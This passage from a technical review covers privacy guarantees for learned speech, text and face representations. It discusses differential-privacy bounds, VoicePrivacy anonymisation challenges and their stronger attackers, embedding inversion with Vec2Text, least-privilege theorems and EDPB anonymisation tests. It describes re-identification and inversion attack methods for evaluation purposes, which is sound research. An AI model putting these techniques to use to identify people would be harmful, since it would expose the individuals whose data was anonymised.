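| ε per release | Highest possible success, one release | After ten releases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 35.5% | practically 100% |
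| 8 | 96.8% | practically 100% |

These are upper limits, and a real attack may succeed much less often. But a developer who advertises ε = 8 has guaranteed almost nothing about a list of 100 people.

Unlike total variation, ε also limits rare but certain identifications. The TAR can be at most e^ε times the FAR, so at ε = 1 an attacker who accepts one false match in 10,000 accepts at most 2.7 true matches in 10,000. After George and colleagues' erasure, CLIP still had a TAR of 13.0% at that FAR. If that estimate is accurate, no guarantee with ε below about 7.2 could have held. One release reveals at most 1.44ε bits, so 14 releases at ε = 1 could be enough to single out one person in a million.

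The limit on accuracy applies to the service as well as to the attacker. If a device adds noise to the whole representation at ε = 1, the service can correctly answer a yes-or-no question, where both answers are equally likely, at most e/(e + 1), or 73%, of the time. This is why recent speech systems add noise only to the part of the representation that describes the voice.

### Replacing a voice

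Tsaprazlis, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?*, turn a recording into a transcript and a speaker vector of 2,048 numbers, randomise the vector, and synthesise new speech from the two. Their simplest method adds Laplace noise, which is the standard choice for a guarantee of this kind. The noise has a random direction, and its average length is

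d · Δ / ε

where *d* is the number of dimensions and Δ is the greatest possible distance between two speakers' vectors. At ε = 1, the noise would be 2,048 times as long as the distance between the two most different voices. Tsaprazlis and colleagues accordingly found that this method needs prohibitively large values of ε.

They instead replace the vector with a real donor's, taken from a public collection. The system scores each donor by cosine similarity *s* to the original speaker and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(εs/4). Changing the speaker changes each score by at most 2, so each donor's weight and the sum of all the weights change by at most a factor of e^(ε/2). The probability of picking any given donor therefore changes by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 1, the most similar donor is at most 1.65 times as likely to be picked as the least similar one, so the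 choice is almost uniform.

Tsaprazlis and colleagues report that this brings the equal error rate to chance level at small values of ε without making the synthetic speech worse. But the speech no longer sounds like the original speaker, which matters if a service needs to recognise its users.

Tsaprazlis and colleagues also suggest a way around composition. An earlier system added noise to every short frame of speech, so the total ε grew with the length of the recording. Their method can instead pick one donor per person and reuse that choice, so ε counts only once. This requires knowing in advance which recordings come from the same person. It also gives all of a person's recordings the same new voice, so anyone can group them and study the words, which the method does not protect.

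### A guarantee that fails its own test

Ngong, D'Iorio and colleagues (2026), in *DP-VOXLET*, protect the speaker vector with Gaussian noise. They use a variant of differential privacy with a parameter μ in place of ε, and it gives a minimum equal error rate for any attacker:

EER ≥ Φ(−μ/2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and μ is the largest distance between any two speakers' vectors, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The system compresses the vector before adding noise because a speech generator produces garbled sound from vectors unlike those in its training data.

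Ngong and colleagues tested the system on LibriSpeech with an attacker trained on anonymised speech. The third column below applies the formula. (Their paper puts the floor at μ = 1 at around 35%, but the formula gives 30.9%.)

| Noise level | μ | Guaranteed EER | Measured EER | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 15.9% | 34.0% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 30.9% | 37.3% | 3.1% |
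| 2 | 0.5 | 40.1% | 36.8% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 46.0% | 39.2% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 48.0% | 41.2% | 3.4% |

The loss in words is tiny. But in the last three rows the attacker exceeded the guarantee's limit for any attacker, so at least one of the guarantee's assumptions must be wrong.

One candidate is the distance calculation. The system caps every vector's length at *U* and treats *U* as the largest possible distance between two vectors, but vectors pointing in opposite directions can be 2*U* apart. Correcting this doubles μ and lowers the last two floors to 42.1% and 46.0%, still above the measured rates.

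A more likely explanation is that the rest of the representation, which passes through without noise, also identifies the speaker. Ngong and colleagues assume that it doesn't, and acknowledge that this is "impossible to prove". They conclude from their experiments that the leakage is minimal, but the gap in the table suggests otherwise, although part of it could be due to chance. Tsaprazlis and colleagues' system is less vulnerable to this problem because only a transcript passes through, but a person's choice of words can also identify them.

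Local differential privacy also requires noise in what the system releases. *Universal Semantic Disentangled Privacy-preserving Speech Representation Learning* (2025) describes a speech encoder trained with Laplace noise to give stronger guarantees than adversarial training. The system leaves the noise out at inference, so local differential privacy does not hold for the output, though the training may still make speakers harder to identify.

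### Text and images

Work on text usually uses a weaker definition, *metric* differential privacy, which lets the probability of any output differ by a factor of up to e^(εd) between two inputs at distance *d*. Only similar texts are therefore guaranteed to stay hard to tell apart. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000 for two texts whose vectors are a distance of 1 apart. Tsaprazlis and colleagues rejected this definition for voices because it gives the least protection to people with distinctive voices, who are the easiest to identify.

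Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, measured how much usefulness embeddings lose under metric privacy. They used Vec2Text to recover names and other sensitive words from noisy vectors, then checked how well the vectors still captured similarity between sentences. They compared ordinary Laplace noise with their own method, SPARSE, which learns which dimensions reveal chosen concepts and adds most of the noise there.

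| ε | Words recovered, Laplace | Usefulness, Laplace | Words recovered, SPARSE | Usefulness, SPARSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 60.1% | 74.3 | 60.1% | 74.3 |
| 40 | 48.5% | 74.0 | 47.5% | 74.2 |
| 20 | 38.2% | 72.5 | 37.0% | 73.3 |
| 10 | 22.3% | 60.7 | 19.3% | 65.3 |
| 5 | 7.4% | 29.3 | 4.3% | 34.1 |

The vectors stay useful down to about ε = 20, where the attacker still recovers more than a third of the sensitive words. SPARSE does somewhat better, but its guarantee uses a distance that depends on the learned dimensions. If SPARSE treats a dimension as harmless, it may add almost no noise there, and the guarantee for differences along that dimension can be 1,000 times weaker.

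The low figures at ε = 5 also depend on the attacker. A simple classifier that predicts which words are present recovered 19.4% of the sensitive words from the Laplace-protected vectors, while Vec2Text recovered 7.4%. Vec2Text was the stronger attack without noise.

Wang and colleagues attacked vectors with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01, which provides no useful formal guarantee. If two texts have vectors 0.5 apart, μ is 50 and the guaranteed equal error rate is practically zero. The attack reached 78% of the BLEU score that Vec2Text gets from noiseless GTR-base vectors.

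*ScoreShield* (2026) describes a face-recognition method that splits each photograph into frequencies, drops the average brightness, and adds noise with a separate privacy budget for each remaining frequency. Other systems add noise to identity features. *Towards Privacy-preserving Photorealistic Self-avatars in Mixed Reality* (2025) reports that one of them, IdentityDP, works well with the ArcFace recogniser but fails to generalise when its assumptions don't hold. *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* (2025) concludes that differential privacy alone is not enough to protect face embeddings, and combines compression, encryption and an irreversible transformation.

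Zhao and colleagues compared local differential privacy with adversarial training on face photographs and census records. The noise added for local differential privacy hid the protected traits, but could reduce accuracy on the intended task much more than adversarial training did. They judged adversarial training to be the better trade-off. However, the comparison is uneven, because local differential privacy gives a guarantee for every trait against every attacker, while adversarial training protects one trait at a time.

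### Bounds on reconstruction error

A different kind of guarantee limits how closely an attacker can rebuild the input. It depends on *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the distribution of the representation changes when the input changes slightly. Suppose the encoder is *f* and the device releases Z = f(x) plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If *J* is the matrix of slopes of *f* at *x*, the Fisher information is JᵀJ/σ². For an input of *d* numbers, the Cramér–Rao bound, a classical result in statistics, then gives

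mean squared error per number ≥ d σ² / (sum of the squared entries of J)

For a single number, with a slope of 3 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, the mean squared error is at least 0.36/9 = 0.04, so a typical guess is off by at least about 0.2. With no noise, the bound is zero.

The bound applies only to *unbiased* attackers, whose guesses are right on average for every possible input. Real attackers use what they know about likely inputs. If the number always lies between 0.4 and 0.6, an attacker who ignores the representation and answers 0.5 has a squared error of at most 0.01, well below the minimum set by the bound.

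A Bayesian version, the van Trees inequality, covers biased attackers too. For one number it is

mean squared error ≥ 1 / (average Fisher information + prior information)

The prior information measures how concentrated the likely inputs are. If the inputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1, the prior information is 100. Adding it to the example's Fisher information of 25 lowers the minimum from 0.04 to 0.008. For faces or sentences, nobody knows the prior distribution.

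Even when the bound is valid, an attacker may still be able to identify the person. Making a photograph much darker, for example, causes a large squared error but leaves the face recognisable. The bound is also an average over the whole input, so an attacker might recover almost exactly the few features that distinguish people and get everything else wrong. For text, derivatives exist only with respect to the vectors that represent words, and an inexact guess at a vector may still lead to the right word.

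### What a useful representation must reveal

Some researchers hoped to avoid these drawbacks by training encoders to keep only what a task needs. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is usually impossible. Anyone who uses the service has to disclose what the task's answer *Y* reveals, which the paper calls the *fundamental leakage*. A representation *Z* satisfies the least-privilege principle at level γ if, for every attribute *S* of the input, the best attacker is at most 2^γ times as likely to guess *S* correctly from *Z* and *Y* together as from *Y* alone.

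They measure usefulness similarly, as the factor by which *Z* improves the best guess of *Y*. They prove that if every answer has some chance of being correct for every input, a representation that satisfies the principle at level γ can't improve guesses of *Y* by more than a factor of 2^γ. For example, if a representation raises accuracy on a task from 50% to 80%, a factor of 1.6, then some attributes are about 1.6 times or more as easy to guess from the representation as from the answer alone.

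The condition is realistic for subjective labels, such as whether somebody is smiling. It fails when the input completely determines the answer, but then the device can compute the answer and send only that.

Stadler and colleagues tested this on 13,143 face photographs with twelve attributes, using each attribute in turn as the task. For every task, an attacker gained more on at least one other attribute than the model did on the task. When they used adversarial training to hide the attribute that leaked most, another one leaked instead, which they call the "whack-a-mole" effect.

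They also prove that local differential privacy implies the least-privilege principle at the same level. So least-privilege training can't be more useful than the theorem already allows for noise, at least where the theorem's condition holds.

The theorem shows that a useful representation leaks some attribute, but not that the attribute must be identity. Suppose a device sends only whether the speaker said "yes" or "no", and everyone says each word equally often. Then the message is useful and reveals nothing about who spoke. If transcribers sometimes mislabel the recordings, the theorem applies, but the leaked information is about the word actually spoken. The theorem does undermine a developer's claim that features can't reveal identity because they contain only what the task requires.

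Other theorems deal with one chosen attribute, so they can apply to identity. Suppose the correct answer to some question is "yes" for 40% of Ana's messages and 10% of Ben's. A classifier's rates of "yes" for the two can differ by at most the total variation distance between their representations. If the rates are closer together than the true ones, the classifier must be making mistakes:

error rate for Ana + error rate for Ben ≥ 0.30 − TV

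If the representation completely hides which of them is writing, the two error rates add up to at least 30 points. Zhao and colleagues prove a similar but looser inequality with a different measure of distance. It would guarantee only about 5 points here. Zhang and colleagues prove one for classifiers whose output can't change too abruptly. In their experiment on celebrity photographs, the strongest protection reduced an attacker's accuracy at guessing gender from 81% to 57%, and accuracy at detecting grey hair fell from 91% to 81%.

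The accuracy lost by hiding identity depends on how much the desired answers differ from person to person. Anonymising a voice need not make a transcript worse if everyone reads the same kind of text. But if Ana writes about her chess club and Ben about his dialysis, an assistant can't understand both correctly from representations that hide which of them is writing.

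## Voice anonymisation: privacy scores under stronger attackers

Guaranteeing privacy against every attacker requires more noise than most products can tolerate, so most claims that features are private rest on failed attacks. Voice anonymisation is a good test of such claims because researchers have repeatedly attacked the same systems with better methods. An anonymiser outputs speech rather than features sent to a server, but it builds that speech from internal representations of what somebody said. If those representations still encode the speaker's identity, the new speech can too.

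### How an anonymiser replaces a voice

VoicePrivacy is a series of public competitions that began in 2020. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) review the third, held in 2024, in which 13 teams entered 36 systems. One of the organisers' own baselines works in four steps:

1. *Content features.* A speech-recognition network turns the recording into a sequence of vectors of 256 numbers, which are supposed to describe only the speech sounds.
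2. *Pitch.* An algorithm measures how high or low the voice is at each moment.
3. *A substitute speaker vector.* The system computes a vector that describes the speaker's voice and compares it with the vectors of other people. It picks 100 at random from the 200 least similar and averages them.
4. *Synthesis.* A neural network generates new speech from the content features, the pitch and the substitute vector.

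Only the third step hides the speaker. Any information about the speaker in the content features and the pitch passes unchanged to the synthesiser. Some designers therefore round each content vector to the nearest entry in a fixed list. The most drastic approach keeps only a transcript and has a text-to-speech program read it aloud.

Privacy scores in 2024 varied widely between anonymisation methods. The standard attacker's equal error rate (EER) was 4.6% on unprotected speech. Systems that replaced each WavLM vector with an average of the most similar vectors from another speaker typically had EERs below 10%. B5, a baseline with rounded content features, reached 34%. A system that kept only the transcript reached 49.5%, practically chance, but it lost the speaker's tone. A classifier choosing among four emotions was right 30.6% of the time on that system's output, compared with 71% on the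 original recordings.

### What the attacker knows

The field distinguishes attackers by what they know about the anonymiser:

- An *ignorant* attacker doesn't know that anyone has altered the recording. This attacker compares it with ordinary recordings of the target, using a speaker recogniser trained on ordinary speech.
- A *lazy-informed* attacker runs the target's recordings through the same anonymiser first, so that both sides of the comparison have gone through the same processing, but keeps the ordinary recogniser.
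- A *semi-informed* attacker also anonymises a large set of training recordings and trains the recogniser on them. Because the attacker knows who spoke in each training recording, the recogniser can learn whatever traces of the speaker survive. The attacker still doesn't know which substitute voice the system picked for a particular recording.

The first competition, whose results appear in *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021), used all three attackers. The 2022 and 2024 competitions kept only the semi-informed one.

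The difference between the last two attackers can be large. In *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure*, Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues compared anonymised recordings with anonymised samples of 40 speakers and counted how often the right speaker came first, which happens 2.5% of the time by chance. For B5, a recogniser trained on ordinary speech scored 2.5%, so a lazy-informed test would have found no leak. A recogniser trained on B5's own output scored 7.6%. For another baseline, B3, the rate rose from 3.6% to 12.8%. Retraining doesn't always help the attacker. For one submitted system, T8-5, the rate went from 6.3% to 4.6%, a difference small enough to be chance.

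### The Attacker Challenge

In 2024 the organisers tested every anonymiser against the same semi-informed attacker, an ECAPA-TDNN recogniser trained from scratch on anonymised speech. They knew that somebody could build a stronger attacker, so they held a second competition in which teams did the attacking. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for seven systems, three of the organisers' baselines (B) and four team entries (T). The EERs in this table are from the original 2024 attacker.

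| System | How it rebuilds the voice | EER, 2024 attacker |
|---|---|---|
| B3 | From a phonetic transcript with randomly altered pitch and loudness, in an artificial voice | 27.3% |
| B4 | A language model turns content tokens into sound tokens in another person's voice | 30.3% |
| B5 | From rounded content features and the original pitch | 34.3% |
| T12-5 | Like B5, but with smoother pitch | 33.2% |
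| T25-1 | Like B5, but in the style of another person's recording with a similar emotion | 39.8% |
| T10-2 | With an audio codec trained to separate words, speaker and emotion | 40.8% |
| T8-5 | Chooses at random, for each recording, between reading out a transcript and swapping WavLM vectors | 40.9% |

Attackers received the anonymised test recordings, the target speakers' recordings before and after anonymisation, and a description of each system, with its code where available. For training, they had 104,014 recordings of 921 other people, also before and after anonymisation. The test pairs came from LibriSpeech, in the same numbers as the 2019 test of adversarial training.

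Forty-one teams registered, and 11 submitted a total of 55 sets of results. Depending on the anonymiser, the best attacker lowered the EER by 7 to 18 points, or 25% to 44% of its original value. The organisers concluded that the 2024 competition had overestimated the privacy of its best systems. These still gave moderate protection, with EERs above 25%. (In their 2026 review, Tomashenko and colleagues say in one place that the four team entries stayed above 20%, and in another that they fell below it.)

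A fairly simple attack won against six of the seven systems. It took a recogniser already trained to tell ordinary voices apart and adapted it to anonymised speech using LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The standard attacker was trained only on anonymised speech from 921 speakers. The winning attack on T8-5 combined a recogniser trained on a mixture of datasets with a statistical scoring model fitted to anonymised speech. Other successful teams also adapted large pretrained models, or stretched and compressed the sound spectrum of the training recordings to make them more varied.

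### Three attackers on one system

T8-5 shows how far a privacy score can fall when the attacker's knowledge stays the same. In *SegReConcat*, Arefeen, Miao and colleagues attacked the same seven systems by changing the attacker's training recordings. They cut each anonymised recording into words, shuffled them, and added the result to the end of the unshuffled recording. They also tried hiding random parts of the sound spectrum during training.

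| Attacker, all semi-informed | EER on T8-5 |
|---|---|
| Standard 2024 recogniser | 40.9% |
| A recogniser twice as wide, trained until it stopped improving | 38.6% |
| The wider recogniser, with shuffled words and hidden parts of the spectrum | 25.3% |

Shuffling may help because the recogniser can't rely on long stretches of speech and has to learn how a person pronounces single words. But it helped only when the recogniser trained on both the original and shuffled speech. Training on the shuffled words alone was slightly worse than ordinary training.

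The same shuffling lowered the EER by only 1 to 4 points for four other systems, and raised it by about 2 points for B5 and T12-5. Arefeen and colleagues suggest that rounding the content features had already broken up the flow of speech in those two, so shuffling added nothing. But T25-1 also rounds its features, and shuffling did improve the attack on it. A developer who tested B5 with this method would have concluded that the older attack could not be made stronger, yet the competition's winning method lowered the EER of every system it attacked.

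### Identity in the words

One entry in the Attacker Challenge trained only on text. The organisers flagged it as non-compliant because it used BERT, a language model that the team had not declared. Its approach still matters because an anonymiser has to preserve the words to be useful, so replacing the voice can't stop an attacker who identifies people by what they say.

How much this matters depends on the recordings. LibriSpeech contains recordings of volunteers reading audiobooks, and Chandra and colleagues left words out of their analysis, reasoning that they reflect the book's author more than the reader. That is a good reason to doubt that the words reveal the reader's own habits, but an attacker doesn't need those. If a volunteer's known and anonymous recordings come from the same novel, the characters' names can link them. The test would then exaggerate how identifying words are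 in general, and an attack that seems to work by recognising voices might work partly by matching books.

In ordinary conversation, people have their own recurring topics, as did the developers whose chatbot prompts Pham and colleagues matched. A caller who mentions the same employer or illness in each call is easy to link, however well the system disguises the voice. The standard 2024 attacker did not deliberately use the words. An EER near 50% for a transcript-only system therefore means that this attacker could not link speakers by sound. It does not measure whether their words would identify them.

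### The 2026 attacker

For the fourth competition, the organisers kept the standard attacker semi-informed but made it much stronger. According to *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, it combines WavLM's features with an ECAPA-TDNN recogniser. The organisers first trained it on about 9,000 hours of speech that several voice-conversion programs had changed from one person's voice to another's. This training is relevant because most anonymisers are also voice converters. The attacker is then trained on the output of the anonymiser being tested.

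The plan includes its results against the organisers' baselines, three of which also appeared in the Attacker Challenge:

| Speech | EER, 2024 attacker | EER, 2026 attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| B3 | 27.3% | 16.9% |
| B4 | 30.3% | 14.3% |
| B5 | 34.3% | 21.3% |

B4 also went from looking more private than B3 in 2024 to looking less private in 2026. A fourth baseline, B2, alters the resonances of the voice by signal processing and uses no neural network. It scored 4.7%, hardly better than no protection.

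Part of the fall in EER comes from a change in the test rather than the better attacker. The 2024 test compared women only with women and men only with men, while the 2026 test also compares women with men, which nearly doubles the number of different-speaker pairs. If an anonymised voice still reveals the speaker's sex, many of the new pairs are easy to reject, and the EER falls even if the attacker hasn't improved. Measuring the attacker's own contribution would require running both attackers on the same pairs.

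The 2026 competition also has a multilingual track, and comparing its three baselines comes close to an experiment on which internal features carry the speaker's identity. All three replace the speaker vector. BM1 passes on content features from HuBERT and the pitch. BM2 passes on a phonetic transcript and slightly altered versions of the original pitch, loudness and timing. BM3 is the same as BM2 except that it passes on only the transcript, and a model predicts the pitch, loudness and timing from it.

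| EER, 2026 attacker | French | Spanish | English | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 7.5% | 4.9% | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| BM1: HuBERT features and pitch | 2.5% | 1.7% | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| BM2: transcript with original pitch, loudness and timing | 16.6% | 10.0% | 8.5% | 12.1% |
| BM3: transcript only | 46.5% | 45.7% | 22.7% | 47.3% |

BM1's output was easier to match than the unprotected recordings in all four languages, perhaps because the attacker had trained on BM1's output. Replacing the speaker vector did not hide the speaker's identity because the HuBERT features still encoded it, as expected from the probing experiments on HuBERT.

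The difference between BM2 and BM3 shows that pitch, loudness and timing also identify people. Chandra and colleagues found further evidence for this when they tested a recogniser trained to rely on rhythm, speaking style and accent. It ranked the correct speaker first more often than ECAPA-TDNN did on six of the seven systems from the Attacker Challenge. An anonymiser that preserves the speaker's expression will probably also preserve some of these cues. BM3 removes them, but a classifier choosing among four emotions does no better than chance on its output.

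BM3's scores of about 46% in three languages look close to perfect, but it scores only 22.7% in English, even though it works the same way in every language. The attacker was trained on converted English audiobooks, so it may be better at attacking English speech. If so, the high scores would reflect the attacker's training more than BM3's privacy protection, and an attacker trained similarly in French or German could lower them.

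### What the equal error rate leaves out

An EER is an average, and some people may be much easier to identify than it suggests. In the 2024 competition, the attacker's EER on unprotected speech was 8.8% for women and 0.4% for men. Among the submitted systems, T17 scored 34% for women and 20% for men, while T33-2 scored 24% for women and 37% for men. Differences between individuals within each group can be larger still. Tomashenko and colleagues point out that the EER can stay the same while the risk to particular people changes, so a system with a high EER can still leave a few people easy to recognise.

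The EER also doesn't match the requirements of data-protection law. In their 2014 guidance, European regulators assess anonymisation by whether somebody can single a person out, link records about the same person, or infer information about them. According to Tomashenko and colleagues, newer measures based on singling out and linking show larger remaining risks than the EER did.

Šterns, Bäckstrom and colleagues make two further criticisms in *Linkage-Based Adversarial Framework for Voice Privacy Evaluation*. The EER comes from authentication, where a system accepts or rejects each person, and it doesn't measure how confident an attacker can be about a particular identity. More fundamentally, an attack's score describes how one defence performed against one attacker on one dataset, not a fixed property of the anonymiser, so scores from different studies may not be comparable even if both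 used a "semi-informed" attacker. T8-5's three scores support this point.

T10-2 has the most misleading EER. At 40.8%, it is almost identical to T8-5's 40.9%. But when Chandra and colleagues used recognisers trained on each system's output to identify the speaker among 40 people, they succeeded 4.6% of the time for T8-5 and 69.4% for T10-2. The T10-2 rate is higher than the 56.6% they got on unprotected speech with an ordinary recogniser.

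They trace the high EER to how the team prepared its data. The rules require a system to choose a substitute voice separately for each recording. T10-2's developers did not follow this rule for the training data, which produced a weaker attacker. Chandra and colleagues also suspect that the team left the enrolment recordings in the speakers' original voices. The official test would then have compared original voices with substitute ones, and the mismatch alone could make the EER high. Chandra and colleagues pooled all the recordings before matching them, which avoided the problem. (If T10-2 gives each person one fixed substitute voice, part of the 69.4% may come from recognising that voice. This would let an attacker group a person's recordings, but not necessarily connect them to the person's real voice.)

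### The standards institute's benchmarks

In a 2025 benchmark, Seo and colleagues at NIST measured identity leakage in the five systems from their soft-biometric test, using telephone recordings of 223 Americans and three ready-made speaker recognisers. Besides measuring the EER, they ranked the original recordings by similarity to each anonymised one and noted how often the right speaker came first or among the top 50.

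Three of the systems had almost the same EER when averaged over the recognisers and two substitute voices per speaker: 34.6% for VOXLET, 35.0% for the baseline, kNN-VC, and 35.7% for RASP. But the right speaker came first 12.3% of the time for VOXLET and 3.0% for the other two, compared with 0.5% for shuffled labels. The right speaker was in VOXLET's top 50 for 45% of recordings. An attacker who can follow up 50 candidates would therefore much prefer to attack VOXLET, but the EERs do not show this difference in risk.

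A larger study, *Beyond EER* (Seo, Aulov and colleagues, 2026), added recordings of people whose first language is Spanish or Hindi, a fourth recogniser and an intelligibility test. The table shows four of its results. The second column gives how often ECAPA-TDNN ranked the right speaker first, and the third gives a classifier's AUC for telling men from women, where 0.5 is chance.

| System | EER | Right speaker first | AUC for sex | Words wrong in the transcript |
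|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOXLET | 27.8% | 23.1% | 0.855 | 24% |
| RASP | 38.9% | 7.8% | 0.922 | 44% |
| Baseline | 39.6% | 4.3% | 0.569 | – |
| SHADOW | 45.4% | 2.7% | 0.955 | 37% |
| PHORTRESS | 49.8% | 1.6% | 0.464 | 70% |

PHORTRESS was the most private on every measure, but its speech was also the hardest to understand, with 70% of words wrong. SHADOW's EER was close to chance, but its output almost always revealed the speaker's sex. In the institute's earlier test, SHADOW's AUC for sex was 0.538. The recordings can't explain the change, since SHADOW's Soft Biometric Leakage Score fell from 0.874 to 0.542 on what appear to be the same 223 speakers. The classifier, the system or the scoring must have changed, so the earlier figure was a poor basis for a lasting claim.

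The study's similarity measure is harder to use. Seo and colleagues fitted canonical correlation analysis on 80% of the pairs of original and anonymised vectors and tested it on the rest, which avoids the overestimation that affects small samples. PHORTRESS scored 0.694 and the other systems 0.87 to 0.90. But randomly shuffled pairs scored 0.734, which is surprisingly high for unrelated vectors and leaves little room to distinguish no relationship from a strong one.

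The institute's attackers also know less than those in the VoicePrivacy competitions. They compare original recordings with anonymised ones, using recognisers that were never trained on the systems' output, which makes them "ignorant" attackers in VoicePrivacy's terms. PHORTRESS therefore scored 49.8% against the weakest of the three attacker types, and a semi-informed attacker might do considerably better.

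The two programmes also have different aims. The institute's tests reward an anonymiser for giving each person one consistent substitute voice, so that listeners can follow who is speaking, while VoicePrivacy requires the voice to be chosen independently for each recording. SHADOW's anonymised recordings of the same person matched one another with an EER of 5.5%. This consistency meets the institute's criterion but carries the same grouping risk as giving each person a single donor voice, as Tsaprazlis and colleagues did.

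### The case for keeping the equal error rate

The EER is practical because it needs no threshold and doesn't require researchers to guess how many candidates an attacker will search through. The 2026 competition kept it as the official privacy measure. Organisers set minimum EERs of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and rank the systems that reach each level by how well they preserve words and emotions.

The EER also agrees with the alternatives more often than the criticisms suggest. Apart from T10-2, the systems in the Attacker Challenge rank in almost the same order for privacy by EER and by Chandra and colleagues' rate of naming the speaker. B3 has the lowest EER and the highest naming rate, at 12.8%, and T8-5 has the highest EER and the lowest naming rate, at 4.6%. T10-2's EER was misleading because of how its team prepared the recordings, and any other measure calculated from the same mismatched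 comparisons would have been misleading too.

Chandra and colleagues, who propose a replacement for the EER, warn that their measure also overstates privacy if the attacker is weak. VOXLET's leak was visible under some measures but not others. The attacker mattered more for B5, where the naming rate that Chandra and colleagues prefer stayed at chance until they retrained the recogniser.

Researchers don't have to choose a single measure. Šterns and colleagues observe that all existing measures of this kind use the same two lists of similarity scores, one for same-speaker pairs and one for different-speaker pairs. If researchers published these lists, others could calculate new measures for old systems without the recordings. The scores would still depend on the attacker that produced them, so applying a new measure to the 2024 scores could not reveal what the 2026 attacker found in B4.

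## What a developer would have to show

When the VoicePrivacy organisers let other teams attack seven anonymisers from 2024, all seven protected people less than their scores had suggested. A developer who claims that features identify nobody therefore needs evidence that would hold up against a better attacker. Such claims also have legal consequences in Europe, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only personal data. A company can keep and share anonymous features outside the GDPR, but it may be breaking the law if those features can in fact identify people.

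### The legal test

The GDPR defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether somebody is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, by the company or by anyone else. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a means doesn't count if the likelihood of identification is insignificant in practice, because identification is impossible, is illegal, or would take disproportionate time, money and labour.

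The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, interprets the test in detail in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The public consultation ends on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

In the draft, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that allows them to be treated differently. This doesn't require a name. An advertising firm, for example, can do it by recognising a returning device from its settings and profiling the user under a pseudonym. By the same logic, an attacker who can tell that 50 stored voice vectors come from one unknown caller may already have identified that caller. A developer who shows only that nobody could name the callers has not shown that the vectors are anonymous.

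The EDPB also advises companies not to rely on attackers lacking a motive, because motives are hard to assess and can change. It doesn't count a contract that forbids re-identification as a legal prohibition, and it warns that a business partner who can't carry out an attack might hire somebody who can. Depending on who could obtain the data, the company may have to consider rogue employees, journalists, criminals and foreign intelligence agencies. The EDPB says most documented techniques already run on ordinary hardware, and it expects AI agents to make them cheaper.

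The UK's version of the GDPR has a similar test. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, suggests imagining a *motivated intruder* who wants to identify somebody but has no prior knowledge of the target. The intruder is reasonably competent, searches the internet and public records, and asks people who might know. The regulator does not assume that the intruder has specialist skills, such as hacking, or would commit a crime.

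Taken literally, this test is too easy for representations to pass, since a person with no specialist skills can do little with a list of 512 numbers. But Bajar and colleagues matched brain scans using only public encoders and a fixed distance formula, and a coding agent could write that attack for somebody who can't program. A company that wants a single audit for both jurisdictions should test against the stronger attackers.

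### What regulators ask to see

In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB responded to a question from the Irish regulator by saying that regulators have to decide case by case whether an AI model trained on personal data is anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting training data from it, or of obtaining such data through queries, must be insignificant for every person in the training set. The opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant".

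The EDPB lists evidence that regulators may consider:

- how the developer selected and filtered the training data, and whether it used methods such as differential privacy;
- audits that check whether the developer built the model as planned;
- tests against known attacks, including attribute inference, inversion and reconstruction;
- documents that describe the assumed attackers, who ran the tests, when and how, and the results.

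The opinion also states that passing a test is evidence only of resistance to the attacks in that test. How much testing a regulator expects can depend on who has access, so a public model may need more testing than one that only employees can use. The developer has a duty to demonstrate compliance, and the regulator can conclude that it has failed in that duty if the documents don't let the regulator confirm that it took effective measures.

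The EDPB's opinion covers what a model's weights retain about people in the training data, not the features that a model computes from a new input. It states that the GDPR applies to personal data collected while a model is in use, even if the model is anonymous. A developer therefore can't argue that a speech encoder's output is anonymous just because the encoder is. The opinion's advice on testing and documentation also applies to features, but most of its advice on selecting training data doesn't.

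The 2026 draft is more useful for features. Its three criteria update the 2014 guidance on singling out, linking and inferring. Data that meet all three are anonymous, and data that fail any of them need further analysis.

- *No Record Isolation* requires that no combination of values be unique to one person. A vector of 256 precise numbers practically never occurs twice, so almost any ordinary representation fails. An encoder with only a few possible outputs, like FARE's, could pass.
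- *No Linkage* requires that nobody can connect the data with other data about the same person. The EDPB considers this likely if the information isn't recorded elsewhere and doesn't correlate with similar information from other contexts. Voices and faces are recorded in many places and change slowly, so their features are poor candidates.
- *No Inference* requires that nobody can use the data to learn something about a particular person that doesn't follow from general knowledge.

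Most claims about features will therefore depend on the further analysis, in which the developer has to show that identification is unlikely in practice.

### Anonymous for whom?

The same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The Court of Justice of the EU confirmed this in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB* (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). After the resolution of the Spanish bank Banco Popular, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the agency had not told them about this.

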